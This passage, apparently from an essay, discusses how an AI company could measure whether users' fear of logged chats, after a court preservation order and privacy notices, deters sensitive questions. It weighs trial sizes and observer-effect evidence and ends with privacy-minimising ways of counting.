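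The real events are too close together for this. OpenAI opened its web search to everyone on February 5, 2025, which leaves about 13 undisturbed weeks before the preservation order. Fewer than 12 weeks then separate the June 5 notice from the statement about the police, and the summer holidays take up most of that period. With those data, a comparison of averages could reliably detect a fall of about 6 percent, but a regression with trends could reliably detect only a fall of well over 10 percent. In 2026, less than five weeks separate the *Post*'s article from the Florida arrest.

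The trial avoids this problem by comparing accounts instead of weeks. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9.5 percent of accounts takes about 55,000 accounts in each group, and the result is ready in a month. If only one in five users reads the notice, and the rate among those readers falls by the same 0.5 points, the rate for the whole group falls by 0.1 points, and the company needs about 1.4 million accounts in each group. A small company could not run a trial that large, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

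### When closer logging frightens people

Almost every improvement in these methods requires the company to watch its users more closely. An evaluator would learn more about hesitation from unsent text than from any other signal, but users who found out it was being recorded might hesitate to type at all, so she would be measuring fear that the recording had helped to cause.

The dispute over the preservation order was partly about the same conflict. The newspapers wanted deleted chats because these might differ from the ones users kept, which is also why an evaluator would want them. OpenAI argued that users could not "engage openly" unless they trusted it to delete chats on request. According to OpenAI's filing, at a hearing on May 27, 2025, the judge endorsed a narrower approach in which the company would take a sample to check whether the deleted chats differed from the kept ones. She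 left the wider order in place while the parties worked out the details.

Some evidence suggests that people change their behavior when they know someone is observing them. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes one of his own studies, in which participants knew that researchers were monitoring their social media. Some posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language, though the essay gives no figures for these changes. People who agree to join such a study may mind being watched less than others do, so the effect on chatbot users could be larger. But the participants knew that researchers would look at their posts, whereas a chatbot user is one of millions, so the effect could also be smaller.

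Saha also cites the best-known example, the lighting experiments at the Hawthorne factory in the 1920s, where workers supposedly became more productive whether the lights got brighter or dimmer. This is weak support, because when the economists Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the surviving data in 2011, they did not find the famous pattern and saw only subtle signs of any such effect. The experiments in Switzerland and Kazakhstan described earlier are better evidence that a reminder of surveillance can make people hold back, though the effects were small.

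A company can reduce the problem by collecting less. It can classify questions as they arrive, keep only weekly totals, set a date to stop counting, and have an outside auditor confirm that it stopped. It should not record the text of unsent questions, because the trial and the survey can provide most of the same information.

The company can also measure how much its own counting deters people from asking sensitive questions, by adding a trial group that sees a plain description of the counting. If that group asks 3 percent fewer sensitive questions, a permanent system for detecting losses of 5 percent is hard to justify. Leaving the description in the small print would prevent the loss only until a journalist wrote about it, and users would then learn about both the counting and the concealment.
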